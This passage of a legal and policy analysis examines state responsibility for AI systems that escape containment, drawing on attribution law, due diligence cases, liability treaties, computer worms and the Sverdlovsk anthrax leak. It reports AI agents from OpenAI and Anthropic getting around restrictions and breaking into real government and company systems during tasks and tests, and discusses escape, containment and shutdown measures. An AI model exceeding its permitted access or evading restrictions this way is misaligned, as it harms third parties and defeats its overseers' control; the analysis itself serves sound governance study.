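If a government laboratory was running the AI system, Article 4 applies, and the conduct of any state organ is the state's conduct, whatever the organ's function and however junior the official. Under Article 7, this holds even when officials exceed their authority or disobey instructions. In the Caire case, two Mexican officers tried to extort money from a French national, failed, and shot him. Mexico was responsible because they had acted under cover of their official status. A laboratory rule against connecting test machines to the internet would therefore not relieve the government of responsibility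 if a technician ignored the rule.

The law attributes to the state the conduct of the laboratory's staff, not the copying. The Commission writes that an act of the state must involve an action or omission by a human being or group. Here, that could be the decision to run the system or the failure to isolate it.

If a private developer was running the system, the system's conduct is not normally attributable to the state. Government shares in the company make little difference unless the government used them to bring about the conduct. The OpenAI agent that entered Australian government systems in June 2026 is an example. Nothing in the published accounts would make the break-in an act of the United States.

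A government can become responsible afterwards if it adopts the conduct as its own, under Article 11. When militants seized the US embassy in Tehran in 1979, Iran was responsible for failing to protect the embassy, but the seizure was not at first an act of Iran. It became an act of Iran when Ayatollah Khomeini and other authorities approved the occupation and decided to continue it. A government could similarly adopt a company's conduct if it learned that the company's escaped system was still inside the energy ministry's network and decided to leave it there to collect intelligence. Praising the company's engineers would not be enough by itself.

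Article 11 also lets a government accept responsibility for something it tried to prevent and regrets. After an AI accident, two governments could use it to settle a claim without arguing about who controlled the system, though a government would need a strong diplomatic reason to accept responsibility voluntarily.

The contractor's case is the hardest. Suppose a defense ministry hires a company to search its own network for flaws, and the company's AI system continues into a foreign network. Article 5 covers private companies that the law empowers to exercise governmental authority, such as a security firm that guards prisoners. It applies only while they are using that authority, so a railway company with police powers acts for the state when it polices its stations but not when it sells tickets. A company whose AI decides visa applications under a statute would probably qualify. The ministry's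 contractor probably would not, because looking for software flaws is ordinary technical work.

That leaves Article 8, which covers people who act on a state's instructions or under its direction or control. The International Court of Justice set a demanding test for control in 1986, in Nicaragua's case against the United States over its support for the contra rebels. The Court found that money, supplies and even general control over a highly dependent force were not enough to make the contras' abuses acts of the United States. Nicaragua would have had to prove that the United States had "effective control" of the particular operations in which the abuses took place. In 1999, an appeals chamber of the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal preferred a looser test of "overall control", but the Court reaffirmed its own test in 2007.

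Under this test, the ministry would not be responsible just because it had paid for the system and lent it computers. It probably would be responsible if its officers were directing the session in which the system entered the foreign network, even if the system had ignored a particular instruction. The Commission adds that Article 8 does not extend to conduct that was only loosely connected with an operation and "escaped from the State's direction or control". The Commission had people in mind, but the same wording fits an AI accident well, so the loss of control that makes the accident dangerous also weakens the legal link to the state.

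| Who was running the system | Articles | Is it the state's conduct? |
|---|---|---|
| A government laboratory | 4 and 7 | Yes, even if staff disobeyed instructions |
| A private developer | 8 and 11 | No, unless the government directed it or later adopted it |
| A contractor using governmental powers | 5 and 7 | Yes, while it is using those powers |
| A contractor doing ordinary technical work | 8 | Only if the government instructed, directed or effectively controlled that operation |

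Unfortunately, the effective control test leaves a ministry that supervises its contractor closely more exposed to claims than one that pays its contractor but doesn't supervise the work.

### Whether autonomy breaks the link

Jaemin Lee, a scholar of international law, argues that AI autonomy complicates the rules for attributing conduct to a state. Those rules connect a state to the people who act for it, but an autonomous system may do something that none of those people chose or could have predicted.

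In *State responsibility in relation to military applications of artificial intelligence*, Bérénice Boutin of the Asser Institute in The Hague accepts that an operator may formally supervise a system without any real ability to influence what it does, and that this operator's conduct is then a poor basis for attribution. She looks instead to earlier decisions. If an air defense system fires automatically once someone has switched it on, the conduct that counts is the decision to deploy it and the limits that commanders set. The decision to buy the system can also count, for example if nobody checked that it was reliable. Boutin concludes that there is no "responsibility gap" for states, and Paola Gaeta has argued along similar lines about autonomous weapons.

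This reply works well for a system that does its damage soon after someone activates it, but is less convincing for one that has been outside human control for a year and has changed itself in that time. Boutin concedes that if future systems could evolve beyond human control, their link to any human conduct might be "too vague and weak". A lawyer could then call the AI itself an agent of the state under Article 8, but Boutin dislikes this because it implies that a machine can be a legal person.

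For escapes, the injured state can answer Lee's objection more simply by basing its claim on the failure to contain the system, which happened before the escape and involved identifiable people. The system's later actions would then affect how much of the harm is attributed to that failure. This could still be difficult to argue, but the dispute would be more about the size of the reparation than about whether the state was responsible.

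### When an escape is excusable

A government whose laboratory lost control of a system might plead force majeure. Article 23 of the articles on state responsibility, which the UN General Assembly took note of in 2001, defines this as an irresistible force or unforeseen event, beyond the state's control, that makes it materially impossible to perform an obligation. A typical example is a storm that blows a military aircraft into foreign airspace.

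Force majeure does not excuse a state merely because compliance was difficult. France had agreed to keep two of its agents on a Pacific island after they helped sink the Greenpeace ship *Rainbow Warrior* in New Zealand, but it let them leave early. France pleaded force majeure, and the arbitrators rejected the plea because compliance had not been impossible.

A state also cannot use the excuse if its own conduct caused the situation or if it had accepted the risk. The Commission reads the first exception narrowly. A state can still use the excuse if it contributed to the situation in good faith by doing something it would do differently in hindsight, as long as this did not make the event any less unforeseen.

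The best case for force majeure would be an escape through a previously unknown flaw, like the one OpenAI disclosed in July 2026. A government laboratory could argue that it had not foreseen the flaw. The injured state would reply that laboratories isolate AI models because they foresee escapes, and that all complex software has undiscovered flaws. The injured state probably has the better argument, especially after the events of that summer. A laboratory that left a test machine online through a misunderstanding, as Anthropic and its contractor did, would have almost no chance of succeeding with a force majeure plea, because negligence rules it out even when the harm was accidental.

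A treaty could remove the doubt by stating that governments accept the risk of escapes from their own laboratories. If the treaty required only reasonable care, the excuse would rarely matter, because a careful government would not have breached it.

### What care a government owes

For private systems, the main legal route is due diligence. The injured state claims that the company's government failed to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. It does not have to show that the company acted for that government.

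The classic case concerns a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, whose sulfur dioxide fumes drifted into Washington State and damaged crops and trees. The smelter was private, but in 1941 an arbitral tribunal found Canada responsible. It held that no state may use its territory, or permit its use, in a way that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if there is clear and convincing evidence of the injury. The tribunal had earlier awarded $78,000, and it now set limits on the smelter's emissions.

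*Trail Smelter* is a weaker precedent for AI than its fame suggests. Canada had agreed to the arbitration, and the fumes had been crossing the border for years, so they were no surprise.

The Corfu Channel case is closer to an unexplained accident. In October 1946, two British warships hit mines in Albanian waters, and more than 40 sailors died. The International Court of Justice never established who had laid the mines, but in 1949 it held Albania responsible because Albania knew, or must have known, that they were there and gave no warning. The Court said that every state is obliged not to knowingly allow its territory to be used for acts contrary to the rights of other states. It ordered Albania to pay about £844,000.

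The Court also recognized that Britain could not investigate freely in Albanian territory, and therefore let Britain rely more heavily on circumstantial evidence. This would help a country in Australia's position, since the records of an AI accident usually belong to a developer abroad. It would be harder to prove that the US government knew of the danger. OpenAI itself did not discover the June break-in until mid-August, so the government could hardly have warned anyone in time. But since the disclosures began in July, every government with a major AI developer has had notice that such accidents happen.

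The International Law Commission's *Draft Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (2001) start from the principle that a state's freedom to permit activities in its territory "is not unlimited". Under the articles, a government should require prior authorization and a risk assessment for hazardous activities, consult the states that might be harmed, and notify them without delay in an emergency. The articles cover activities with a low probability of disastrous harm, and many researchers would describe advanced AI that way.

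They are not a treaty either, and they apply only to harm that an activity causes through its physical consequences. The Commission had things like factories, dams and reactors in mind. The articles might cover an escaped AI system that damaged a power station, but probably not one that copied confidential records.

A state can break some of these duties before anything goes wrong. *Procedure and Substance in International Environmental Law*, published by the European Society of International Law, discusses two disputes between Costa Rica and Nicaragua in which the International Court of Justice dealt with such duties. A state must find out whether a project risks significant harm across the border and, if it does, carry out an environmental impact assessment. In 2015, the Court found that Costa Rica should have done this before building a road along a border river, although Nicaragua had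 not proved that the road caused significant harm. A similar duty for AI would let states object to missing oversight without waiting for an accident. In the road case, however, the only remedy was a declaration that Costa Rica had broken its obligation.

### Reasonable steps for frontier AI

Nobody has settled what due diligence requires for the most advanced AI systems. The standard usually rises with the danger and with what people know about it. In an earlier draft on prevention, the International Law Commission wrote that growing knowledge of hazardous activities makes the duty more necessary. So a government that did nothing about AI escapes in 2024 would have a better defense than one that did nothing in 2027.

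The 2026 incidents suggest some measures a government could take. It could require permission for hacking tests that switch off a model's safeguards, and have an independent engineer confirm that the test network has no route to the internet. It could require that each test be watched by someone with the power to stop it. It could also require developers to report break-ins to it within a few days, so that it could warn the affected country much sooner than OpenAI warned Australia. Finally, the government could arrange in advance for cloud companies to search for and delete escaped copies of a model.

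Just Security's *Governing AI Agents Globally*, by staff of the nonprofit Partnership on AI, adds limits on what an agent can technically do and human oversight of high-stakes decisions. It says states "arguably" have a duty of care when they allow companies to develop and deploy AI agents, but that this duty probably would not cover every accident, because responsibility usually arises for foreseeable harm and agents can be unpredictable.

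Nuno Marques, a researcher in law and cybersecurity, is more confident. In March 2026 he argued that responsibility for AI-enabled cyber operations should depend on their effects, on causation, and on what a state could reasonably foresee when it deployed the system. He considers it futile to reconstruct anyone's intentions if even the designers cannot explain what the system did. A state that deploys a system without adequate testing should answer for the predictable results, and only a highly sophisticated or unprecedented manipulation by an outsider might break the chain of causation. This shift away from intent is smaller than Marques suggests, at least relative to the Commission's Articles, which never made intent a general requirement.

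Much of the disagreement about foreseeability comes from how narrowly people describe the accident. Nobody could have predicted that an agent researching medicine spending would enter a Medicare statistics portal, but it is now easy to predict that some agents with internet access will get around restrictions when they cannot finish a task. The broader description makes more sense for due diligence, because the precautions are the same whichever website the agent enters. Marques, however, is writing about systems that states deploy themselves. A government knows less about a private company's tests, so it can fairly say that it foresaw less, at least until it has had time to set up inspections.

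Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025), in *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, argue that international law obliges states to regulate AI to reduce the risk of human extinction, even if nobody has shown that such a catastrophe is likely. They derive this duty from the precautionary principle combined with the right to life in human rights law. Under the precautionary principle, which they consider a general principle of international law, scientific uncertainty is no reason to postpone preventive measures if delay could have irreversible consequences.

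A clear advantage of the argument is that human extinction would include the state's own population. Human rights treaties mainly protect people within a state's own jurisdiction, so they are often hard to use against cross-border harm. The argument's main weakness is its reliance on the precautionary principle. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that the principle's exact legal meaning is disputed, and international courts have been wary of treating it as binding. Even if courts accepted it, a duty to regulate would not specify which regulations were enough.

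Some lawyers go further and deny that any general duty of due diligence exists. Neil McDonald has argued that due diligence is a standard of care within particular rules, such as those on pollution or the protection of embassies, and creates no obligation without one. Britain and Israel have expressed similar doubts about whether a general duty applies in cyberspace. On this view, *Trail Smelter* covers only cross-border air pollution, so Australia could not use it against the United States over a break-in at a statistics website.

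The best reply is that the Court's language in the Corfu Channel case was much broader. But that case concerned mines that Albania must have known about, which is very different from software that nobody knew had escaped. Whichever side is right, an injured state could probably rely on an adequate rule for physical damage. It might not have one for stolen data or quiet copying, which are the more likely results of an early escape. A treaty expressly requiring governments to supervise AI developers would settle the matter for the states that joined.

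### Payment without fault

Under a due diligence standard, people harmed despite a state's due care have no remedy. State responsibility does not cover harm from lawful acts carried out with due care, as the lawyer Robert Rosenstock pointed out in a passage quoted in the United Nations' introduction to the prevention articles. The International Law Commission put this problem on its agenda in 1978 and in 2006 finished a set of non-binding principles under which the operator of a hazardous activity should pay without proof of fault. The Commission left victims free to bring a claim for breach of the duty of prevention as well.

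Boutin suggests that states should discuss strict liability for military AI. They have already accepted it for spacecraft. Under the 1972 Space Liability Convention, a launching state is absolutely liable for deaths, injuries and property damage that its space object causes on the ground or to aircraft in flight. The victim has to show that the object caused the damage, but not that anyone was careless. A state counts as the launching state even if a private company launched the object from its territory, so there is little need to ask whether the company's conduct can be attributed to the state, which is a difficult question for private AI developers.

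On 24 January 1978, the Soviet satellite Cosmos 954, which carried a nuclear reactor, broke up over northern Canada and scattered radioactive debris across a huge area. The search and cleanup cost Canada almost C$14 million. Canada claimed C$6,041,174.70, arguing among other things that the debris had damaged its property by making part of its territory unfit for use. In 1981 the Soviet Union agreed to pay C$3 million without admitting liability. Although nobody disputed whose satellite it was, Canada waited three years and recovered about half of its claim and just over a fifth of its costs.

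An AI version of the convention could make a state liable for any system trained or run in its territory. This rule would be easiest to apply soon after an escape. Later, investigators might still recognize the model from its weights, but if thieves had copied it or others had modified it, several countries could plausibly blame one another. Governments would also have to extend the definition of damage, because the convention covers only physical injury and property damage, and many AI accidents would cause neither.

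Governments chose to make companies pay for nuclear accidents. Under the Paris Convention of 1960 and the Vienna Convention of 1963, the operator of a nuclear plant is liable even if it was not at fault. It must carry insurance, and victims cannot sue its suppliers, which simplifies claims. In return, its liability can be capped. The original Vienna Convention let a country set the cap as low as $5 million per accident. A 1997 protocol raised that minimum to 300 million special drawing rights (an International Monetary Fund unit), or very roughly $400 million.

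| Regime | Who pays | For what | What the victim must show |
|---|---|---|---|
| State responsibility | The state that broke its obligation | All injury caused by the breach | Attribution, breach and causation |
| Space Liability Convention | The launching state, with no cap | Death, injury and property damage | Causation, for damage on the ground or to aircraft |
| Nuclear conventions | The plant's operator, usually up to a cap | Death, injury and property damage, and in later versions some environmental costs | Causation |

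These regimes may encourage caution, but nobody designed them to prevent a catastrophe. The law of state responsibility comes closest, because it requires a state to stop its wrongful conduct as well as pay for it. The *Trail Smelter* tribunal could order lower emissions because the company could turn its furnaces down. An order to stop would be much less effective against an AI system that has already copied itself abroad. Governments wrote the space convention to compensate victims promptly, and the nuclear conventions partly to protect a new industry from claims that nobody would insure. They left the prevention of nuclear accidents to licensing and inspection.

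The largest nuclear accidents went far beyond what these arrangements could handle. The Soviet Union had joined neither nuclear convention when the Chernobyl reactor exploded in 1986, and it paid other countries nothing. Several European governments compensated their own farmers, and none brought a formal claim against Moscow. Japan was also outside the conventions in 2011, but its own law made the operator of the Fukushima plant liable without a cap and required it to have 120 billion yen of insurance or other security. The operator has since paid out more than 10 trillion yen, over 80 times as much, which it could do only because the Japanese government provided the money.

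## What does the record of self-propagating malicious code show?

When malicious code has spread further than planned, governments have blamed whoever released it, but no state appears to have paid for the damage. The nearest technical precedent for an AI system that copies itself is the worm, a program that spreads from computer to computer without anyone's help. Worms have crossed borders by accident and cost companies billions of dollars. But somebody built each of the four worms described here to enter other people's computers, so there was a person or a state to accuse. If an AI system leaves its test environment, nobody may have intended it to enter other computers.

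### Four outbreaks

On 2 November 1988, Robert Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm on the early internet to show how weak its security was. He wanted it to spread widely without anyone noticing, so he wrote it to check whether a computer already had a copy. Administrators could have blocked the worm by making their computers falsely answer yes, so he also wrote it to ignore that answer one time in seven. This was far too often, and copies piled up until perhaps 6,000 computers, or a tenth of the internet at the time, stopped working. Morris and a friend sent anonymous instructions for stopping the worm, but the network was so clogged that the instructions arrived too late.

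An American jury convicted Morris under a computer crime law in 1990, and the judge sentenced him to three years' probation, 400 hours of community service and a fine of $10,050. Morris appealed, arguing that he had not meant to do damage, but the appeals court ruled that prosecutors only had to prove that he had meant to enter the computers without authorization.

Security researchers discovered Stuxnet in 2010. According to *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and International Law on the Use of Force* (Haataja, 2024), the United States and Israel reportedly built it as a weapon to sabotage Iran's uranium enrichment plant at Natanz, where it damaged about 1,000 centrifuges. The plant's computers had no internet connection, so the attackers could not control Stuxnet once it was inside and had to program all its actions in advance.

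They also wrote some limits into the code. A copy on a USB stick would erase itself after infecting three computers, all copies would stop spreading in June 2012, and the destructive part would run only on equipment set up like the equipment at Natanz. Stuxnet still spread widely, and by late September 2010 the security company Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, some 40% of them outside Iran. American officials told the New York Times that a coding error had let it escape on an engineer's laptop, and that President Obama had decided to continue the operation. Symantec's data suggest that it may instead have spread from Iranian companies outside the plant. In either case, the limit on the destructive part worked, and Haataja reports no effects in the other countries Stuxnet reached.

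WannaCry appeared on 12 May 2017. It locked the files on a computer and demanded $300 to unlock them. Within days it had reached more than 200,000 computers in about 150 countries, and English hospitals had to cancel an estimated 19,000 appointments. Marcus Hutchins, a British security researcher, stopped most of the spread on the first day by registering a web address he had found in the code. He did not know at the time that each copy tried to contact that address and shut down if it got an answer.

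WannaCry's makers presumably wanted money, but they could not reliably tell who had paid, and some researchers suspected that the worm had escaped before it was finished. According to *'Russian military behind NotPetya attacks'*, the United States and its closest intelligence partners blamed North Korea, which denied responsibility. American prosecutors charged one North Korean programmer in 2018 and two more in 2021.

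NotPetya did the most damage. On 27 June 2017, Russian military hackers sent it out in an update to an accounting program that many companies in Ukraine used for their taxes. It looked like ransomware, but paying did not bring the files back. It interrupted Ukrainian services including banks, power, airports and the metro, according to DFAT, the Australian foreign ministry, in *Australia attributes NotPetya malware to Russia*. It then spread through the internal networks of international companies with offices in Ukraine. The Danish shipping company Maersk had to reinstall 45,000 PCs and 4,000 servers, and lost $300 million. Estimates of the worldwide cost go as high as $10 billion, according to CyberScoop.

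Russia released NotPetya deliberately, but it is less clear whether it wanted the malware to spread around the world. Some researchers thought the attack was a warning to foreign companies not to do business in Ukraine. But it also hit Russian companies, including the state oil company Rosneft, which suggests that nobody had planned its full extent. Ukraine was the main target. Axios' *White House confirms NotPetya malware was Russian military operation* (2018) cites an estimate by the security firm ESET that 80% of the damage was there. Other accounts give 80% as Ukraine's share of the infections, which is more plausible because a handful of foreign companies reported losses of more than $2 billion.

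The governments that blamed Russia did not try to determine what it had intended. New Zealand's cyber intelligence agency, the GCSB, said in *New Zealand joins international condemnation of NotPetya cyber-attack* that NotPetya's "indiscriminate design" had caused it to spread. On this view, Russia was to blame for the worldwide damage because it had released malware that it had not built to stay in Ukraine.

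### Who paid for NotPetya

On 15 February 2018, Britain, the United States, Australia and New Zealand blamed the Russian military for NotPetya. The White House called the attack "reckless and indiscriminate" and promised "international consequences". In March, the US Treasury imposed sanctions on Russian intelligence agencies and officers, citing NotPetya and interference in American elections. In July 2020, the European Union imposed sanctions on a Russian military intelligence unit, and that October a US federal grand jury indicted six of the unit's officers over NotPetya and other attacks. According to the US Department of Justice's *Six Russian GRU Officers Charged in Connection with Worldwide Deployment* (2020), the attacks cost three of the victims alone nearly $1 billion. Russia denies responsibility, and none of the six officers is known to have appeared in an American court.

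The victims and their insurers bore the cost. The drug company Merck put its losses at about $1.4 billion. Some of its insurers refused to pay because their policies excluded acts of war, and Merck did not settle with the last of them until 2024.

No international court has found a state responsible for any of these worms. *Autonomous Cyber Weapons as AI-Enabled Digital Harms* (Nayak, Malik and colleagues, 2026) looks at eleven cyber operations that governments or researchers have attributed to states. In all eleven, the technical evidence about who was behind the operation was fairly strong, but legal consequences and compensation were "close to absent". The selection is small, but nothing in the wider record contradicts the finding.

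One reason is that the accusations were not legal claims. In *The Attribution of Cyber Operations to States in International Law*, Chen, Coco and other Chinese and European lawyers (2025) distinguish political attribution, which means publicly blaming a state, from technical and legal attribution. They point out that political attribution alone cannot justify countermeasures, which require a breach of international law. The White House statement on NotPetya is four sentences long and does not mention any rule that Russia had broken.

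It might have been hard to find a rule that the unplanned damage broke. Haataja considers three. The ban on the use of force covers unintended effects, but mainly when they resemble those of a conventional attack, such as physical destruction. The ban on intervention requires an intention to coerce the state concerned, and Russia presumably was not trying to coerce Denmark when it disabled Maersk. A state can violate another's sovereignty by accident, but governments disagree about what counts as a violation. France and Iran suggest that any unauthorized entry into their systems is enough, while New Zealand thinks that some entries are not. Britain does not accept that sovereignty is a separate rule that a state can break. Britain was among the first to condemn the damage, but on its own view of the law, the unplanned damage to British companies may have been lawful.

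In *Duties Owed* (2017), Beatrice Walton proposes a way around this problem: applying the duty to prevent and redress serious cross-border harm, best known from pollution cases, to cyberattacks too weak to count as force or intervention. The injured state would have to show serious harm and what caused it, but not that the act itself was unlawful. This approach would suit accidents well, including those involving AI, but no government has yet paid compensation for a cyberattack on this basis.

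The penalties may still have had some effect. No self-spreading attack attributed to a state appears to have done as much damage since 2017. But companies also install security updates faster now, and the harm to Rosneft gave Russia its own reason to be careful, so this is weak evidence that the penalties deterred anyone.

### What governments have promised

In 2015, a group of government experts at the United Nations agreed on eleven norms for how states should behave in cyberspace. One is that states "should not knowingly allow their territory to be used for internationally wrongful acts" using information technology. In 2021, a second group explained that a government that learns of such activity should take reasonable steps, within its abilities, to end it. The group also said that a government does not have to monitor everything on its networks and is not responsible for an incident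 merely because the incident came from its territory.

The norms are voluntary. Haataja notes that the UN reports do not bind states and that no treaty deals specifically with what states do in cyberspace.

The norm on territory would do little to prevent an AI escape even if every government followed it. It applies only to what a government knows, and in 2026 the developers themselves took weeks or months to discover what their systems had done. It also concerns "internationally wrongful acts", which, read literally, leaves out an accident at a private company because it is not the act of a state. The norm would be more useful after an escape. If Australia told the United States that copies of an escaped system were running in an American data center, the US government could no longer say it did not know.

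Governments also disagree about whether the voluntary norm reflects a binding duty. Many European governments, Japan and the African Union say that due diligence is a legal obligation in cyberspace. New Zealand, like Britain and Israel, has said that it is not yet convinced. Britain argues that because states chose to call the norm non-binding, they have not yet shown that they accept a binding rule. Supporters of a binding duty can reply that the 2021 group described the norms as existing alongside international law, not replacing it. Still, if governments agree to voluntary red lines on AI, a state that lets a system escape might later use Britain's argument. Governments could reduce this risk by stating in the text that it does not weaken any duty they already have.

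In July 2025, UN members agreed to replace their series of temporary working groups on cyber security with a permanent forum, the Global Mechanism, starting in 2026. It decides by consensus, so Russia or the United States can block any new commitment. The forum would be an obvious place to discuss AI systems that spread by themselves, but Haataja points out that its predecessors largely ignored autonomy. The UN talks on autonomous weapons have concentrated on physical weapons, and the US military's policy on autonomous weapons explicitly excludes cyber operations.

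### Limiting the spread

Some specialists assume that states will keep hacking each other and ask them to do it more carefully. In *Responsible Cyber Offense* (2021), Perri Adams, Dave Aitel, George Perkovich and JD Work compare two spying campaigns discovered in late 2020 and early 2021. Russian hackers put a backdoor into software from the American company SolarWinds. About 18,000 customers installed the software, but the hackers then disabled the backdoor on most of the networks they did not want to spy on. Chinese hackers broke into tens of thousands of Microsoft email servers and left many open to anyone else who found the way in. Adams and colleagues consider the second campaign much more irresponsible. They want states to test their tools before using them, avoid automated attacks they cannot control, and prevent criminals from taking over the access they create.

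Britain's National Cyber Force, which carries out the country's offensive cyber operations, published its principles in 2023. It says its operations are accountable, precise and calibrated, and it uses "calibrated" to mean that it carefully assesses their likely effects beforehand. Because the operations are secret, outsiders cannot check whether it follows these principles.

Lawyers have proposed more specific limits. Haataja suggests rigorous testing, code that erases itself after a set time, and restrictions on where it can spread. In *Reviewing Autonomous Cyber Capabilities*, Tattersall and Copeland (2021) propose that military lawyers review each autonomous cyber weapon before its use. The lawyers could approve a weapon on conditions, such as blocking it from operating in certain countries, and would have to say when it needed a new review. New reviews matter most for software that can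 change itself, because a month later it may be quite different from what the lawyers approved.

The four worms suggest that limiting where code can work may be more reliable than limiting where it can spread. Morris tried to limit how often his worm copied itself, but he chose the wrong number. Stuxnet's makers failed to limit how far it spread, but the limit on its destructive part held because that part needed equipment that hardly anyone besides the target had. For an AI model, the closest equivalent might be weights that run only on approved chips. A developer would have to set this up before the model escaped, and it would help only if the model could not remove the restriction.

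Nayak and colleagues would tie such precautions to responsibility. They score an autonomous cyber weapon on how well the state using it can understand it, predict it, stop it in time and audit it afterwards. The ability to stop it counts most, at 30% of the total. None of the eleven operations they studied scored as high as they consider necessary, though they chose the weights themselves and call them illustrative.

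The draft treaty clause makes a state responsible for any harm such a weapon does within the limits the state authorized, even if no human chose the target. But a state could escape responsibility by showing that the weapon had passed the test and that the harm came from an action outside its "programmed operational parameters". Although this exception would reward careful preparation, it would be a serious mistake in a treaty on AI red lines. It would excuse the state when a weapon did something nobody programmed it to do, which is the danger the red lines are meant to address.

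### When nobody released it

Haataja's *Autonomous Cyber Capabilities and Attribution in the Law of State Responsibility* (2021) gives the most detailed argument that autonomy changes little about responsibility. He describes autonomy as a kind of control that people exercise in advance, and he argues that the usual rules for military units and contractors therefore still apply when a program does damage that nobody foresaw. Suppose a state hired a company to sabotage one enrichment plant, and the company's program also sabotaged a plant in another country because the company had defined the target too loosely. The mistake would be attributable to the state because the company was still carrying out its mission. The state would avoid responsibility only if the company used the program for its own purposes, such as collecting ransoms.

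In 2024, he applied this reasoning to an imaginary "AI Stuxnet" that receives a goal and works out for itself how to achieve it. The state that released it would be responsible for any unlawful damage it did, in Iran or elsewhere, however unpredictably it behaved.

Haataja's argument rests partly on the claim that a software agent "cannot act contrary to its programming". This describes Stuxnet reasonably well, and perhaps Mayhem, the program that won an American military research agency's automated hacking contest in 2016, although Mayhem's choices often surprised its developers. It describes modern AI models much less well, because developers train a model instead of writing out its behavior, and the trained model may do things they tried to prevent. Haataja could reply that "programming" includes whatever training produces, but then the claim would be true of anything a model does and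 would no longer show that people are in control.

His conclusion does not need this claim, at least when a state releases an AI system on purpose, because the decision to release it is enough. Chen and colleagues worry that AI may obscure the human agency behind an operation. That agency is fairly easy to find when a military unit sends an AI agent into a foreign network, but much harder to find when a system leaves its test environment.

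| Case | Did anyone mean it to enter other people's computers? | Did anyone mean it to spread by itself? | Did it go further than planned? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Morris worm | Yes | Yes | Yes, it made far too many copies |
| Stuxnet | Yes | Yes | Apparently, by leaving Iran |
| WannaCry | Yes | Yes | Possibly |
| NotPetya | Yes | Yes | Probably, by spreading worldwide |
| Claude models' break-ins during tests | No | No | Yes, by reaching real companies |

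The difference in the second column matters even for Morris, whose case otherwise most resembles a test that went wrong. The court could ignore whether he intended the damage because he had intended the break-in. Anthropic's testers intended neither, since they thought Claude was attacking a simulation. A court could not have convicted them on that reasoning, and any case against them would have to rest on their failure to contain the system.

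In other ways an escaped AI system would resemble these worms. Like Stuxnet, it could operate for months before anyone noticed. It could also spread to countries that no one had chosen to target. The people harmed would probably have to pay for most of the damage themselves, unless governments had agreed on a better arrangement beforehand.

An escaped AI system might at first be easier to deal with than a worm. An advanced model has enormous files and needs specialized chips to run, whereas the Morris worm could run on thousands of ordinary machines. The system may also be easier to trace to its source. Russia and North Korea deny responsibility for the attacks attributed to them, but OpenAI and Anthropic reported their own models' break-ins, though late. A developer that expected heavy penalties might be less forthcoming, and the injured state would then have to prove its case. Among Chen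 and colleagues, the Chinese lawyers thought that the burden of proof generally falls on the injured state even in a direct dispute between two governments, while the Europeans would apply that rule in its strict sense only before a court or similar body.

Stopping an AI system that had spread could be much harder. Hutchins could stop WannaCry by registering one web address because every copy contained the same check. Stuxnet's copies had no means of developing a new way to do damage when they found no centrifuges. An AI system could change its methods when one failed, and its copies might change in different ways.

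The closest thing in this record to an accidental escape may be the theft of EternalBlue, a method of breaking into Windows computers that the US National Security Agency had reportedly developed and kept secret. An unknown group calling itself the Shadow Brokers obtained and published it in April 2017. WannaCry, which appeared a month later, and NotPetya both used it. Microsoft had released a fix in March, reportedly after a warning from the agency, but many organizations had not installed it. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, compared the loss to the theft of Tomahawk missiles from the US military. The agency did not release either worm, but it failed to keep a dangerous tool secure, much as a laboratory might fail to contain an AI system. No government appears to have brought a legal claim against the United States for that failure.

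## What do laboratory escapes show about accidents and concealment?

Governments have the most reason to hide an accident when admitting it would reveal something worse. The Soviet Union lied for years about an anthrax leak from a weapons program that it had promised by treaty not to have. Governments with less to hide have often admitted laboratory escapes within weeks, though not always completely. This suggests that heavy penalties for AI accidents could lead governments to hide them, leaving other countries without the early warning they need.

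An AI system that leaves its test environment resembles a pathogen that leaks from a laboratory, because the people in charge of each were trying to contain it. A computer worm is a less close match.

### The leak at Sverdlovsk

In 1979 Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, was a city of 1.2 million people with a military microbiology site known as Compound 19. At the start of April, maintenance workers at the site failed to replace a filter in a vent serving the anthrax production plant, according to Wampler and Blanton (2001), in *U.S. Intelligence on the Deadliest Modern Outbreak*, a collection of declassified American documents. Spores blew out over the city. Senior officers learned of the accident but did not tell city officials or the Defense Ministry in Moscow, according to Dhawan, Pan-ngum and colleagues (2026), in *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks*.

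People began to fall ill on 4 April, and doctors confirmed anthrax a week later. Fire brigades washed buildings and trees, police shot stray dogs, and posters warned residents about uninspected meat. Clinics offered a vaccine to 59,000 people, and about 80% of them took at least one dose. The KGB, the Soviet security service, confiscated the hospital records.

At least 66 people died. The case list in *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues, 1994) shows that at least 41 of them died after doctors confirmed anthrax on 11 April. Inhaled spores can stay in the lungs for weeks before they cause illness, and antibiotics work best before symptoms begin. A warning from Compound 19 on the first day might therefore have saved many of the victims.

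Rumors reached the West that October through a Russian-language newspaper in Frankfurt. American analysts reexamined satellite images and intercepted signals from the spring and found signs of roadblocks and decontamination trucks around Compound 19. On 17 March 1980, the United States asked Moscow for an explanation. At the time, members of the Biological Weapons Convention, the 1972 treaty banning such weapons, were holding their first review conference in Geneva.

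The Soviet foreign ministry replied three days later, according to the U.S. State Department's *Telegram From the Embassy in the Soviet Union* (1980). The ministry said that people had eaten meat from infected cattle, sold without the required veterinary checks, and that this had "no relationship" to the convention. It also accused the United States of trying to discredit the convention during the conference. Time's *Infected meat or a weapon?* reports that a State Department spokesman at first called the explanation "plausible", but senior officials later said they were not satisfied.

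The cover story was believable because anthrax occurred naturally in the region and livestock south of the city had died of it. Matthew Meselson, a Harvard biologist whom the CIA had asked to review the evidence, doubted the American account. In 1988 he arranged for Soviet doctors to present their account in the United States. They described 96 cases, 79 of them intestinal, and 64 deaths. Meselson called the meat explanation "completely plausible and consistent" with what scientists knew about anthrax, and in 1989 he told a Senate hearing that the evidence supported it. The United States had also weakened its credibility by accusing Soviet allies of using a poison called "yellow rain" in Southeast Asia, a charge that proved unsubstantiated.

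Boris Yeltsin had been the Communist Party chief in Sverdlovsk in 1979 and believed that the KGB and the military had lied to him. In February 1992, as president of Russia, he told President George H. W. Bush that the outbreak had come from an accident at a biological warfare facility, and he said so publicly in May. Later that year, Russia's deputy foreign minister admitted that banned work had gone on from 1946 until March 1992, according to The Independent's *Russia broke germ weapons ban*. Some officials continued to deny the leak, including a Russian general responsible for defense against such weapons, who did so in a 1998 newspaper interview.

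### How scientists found the source

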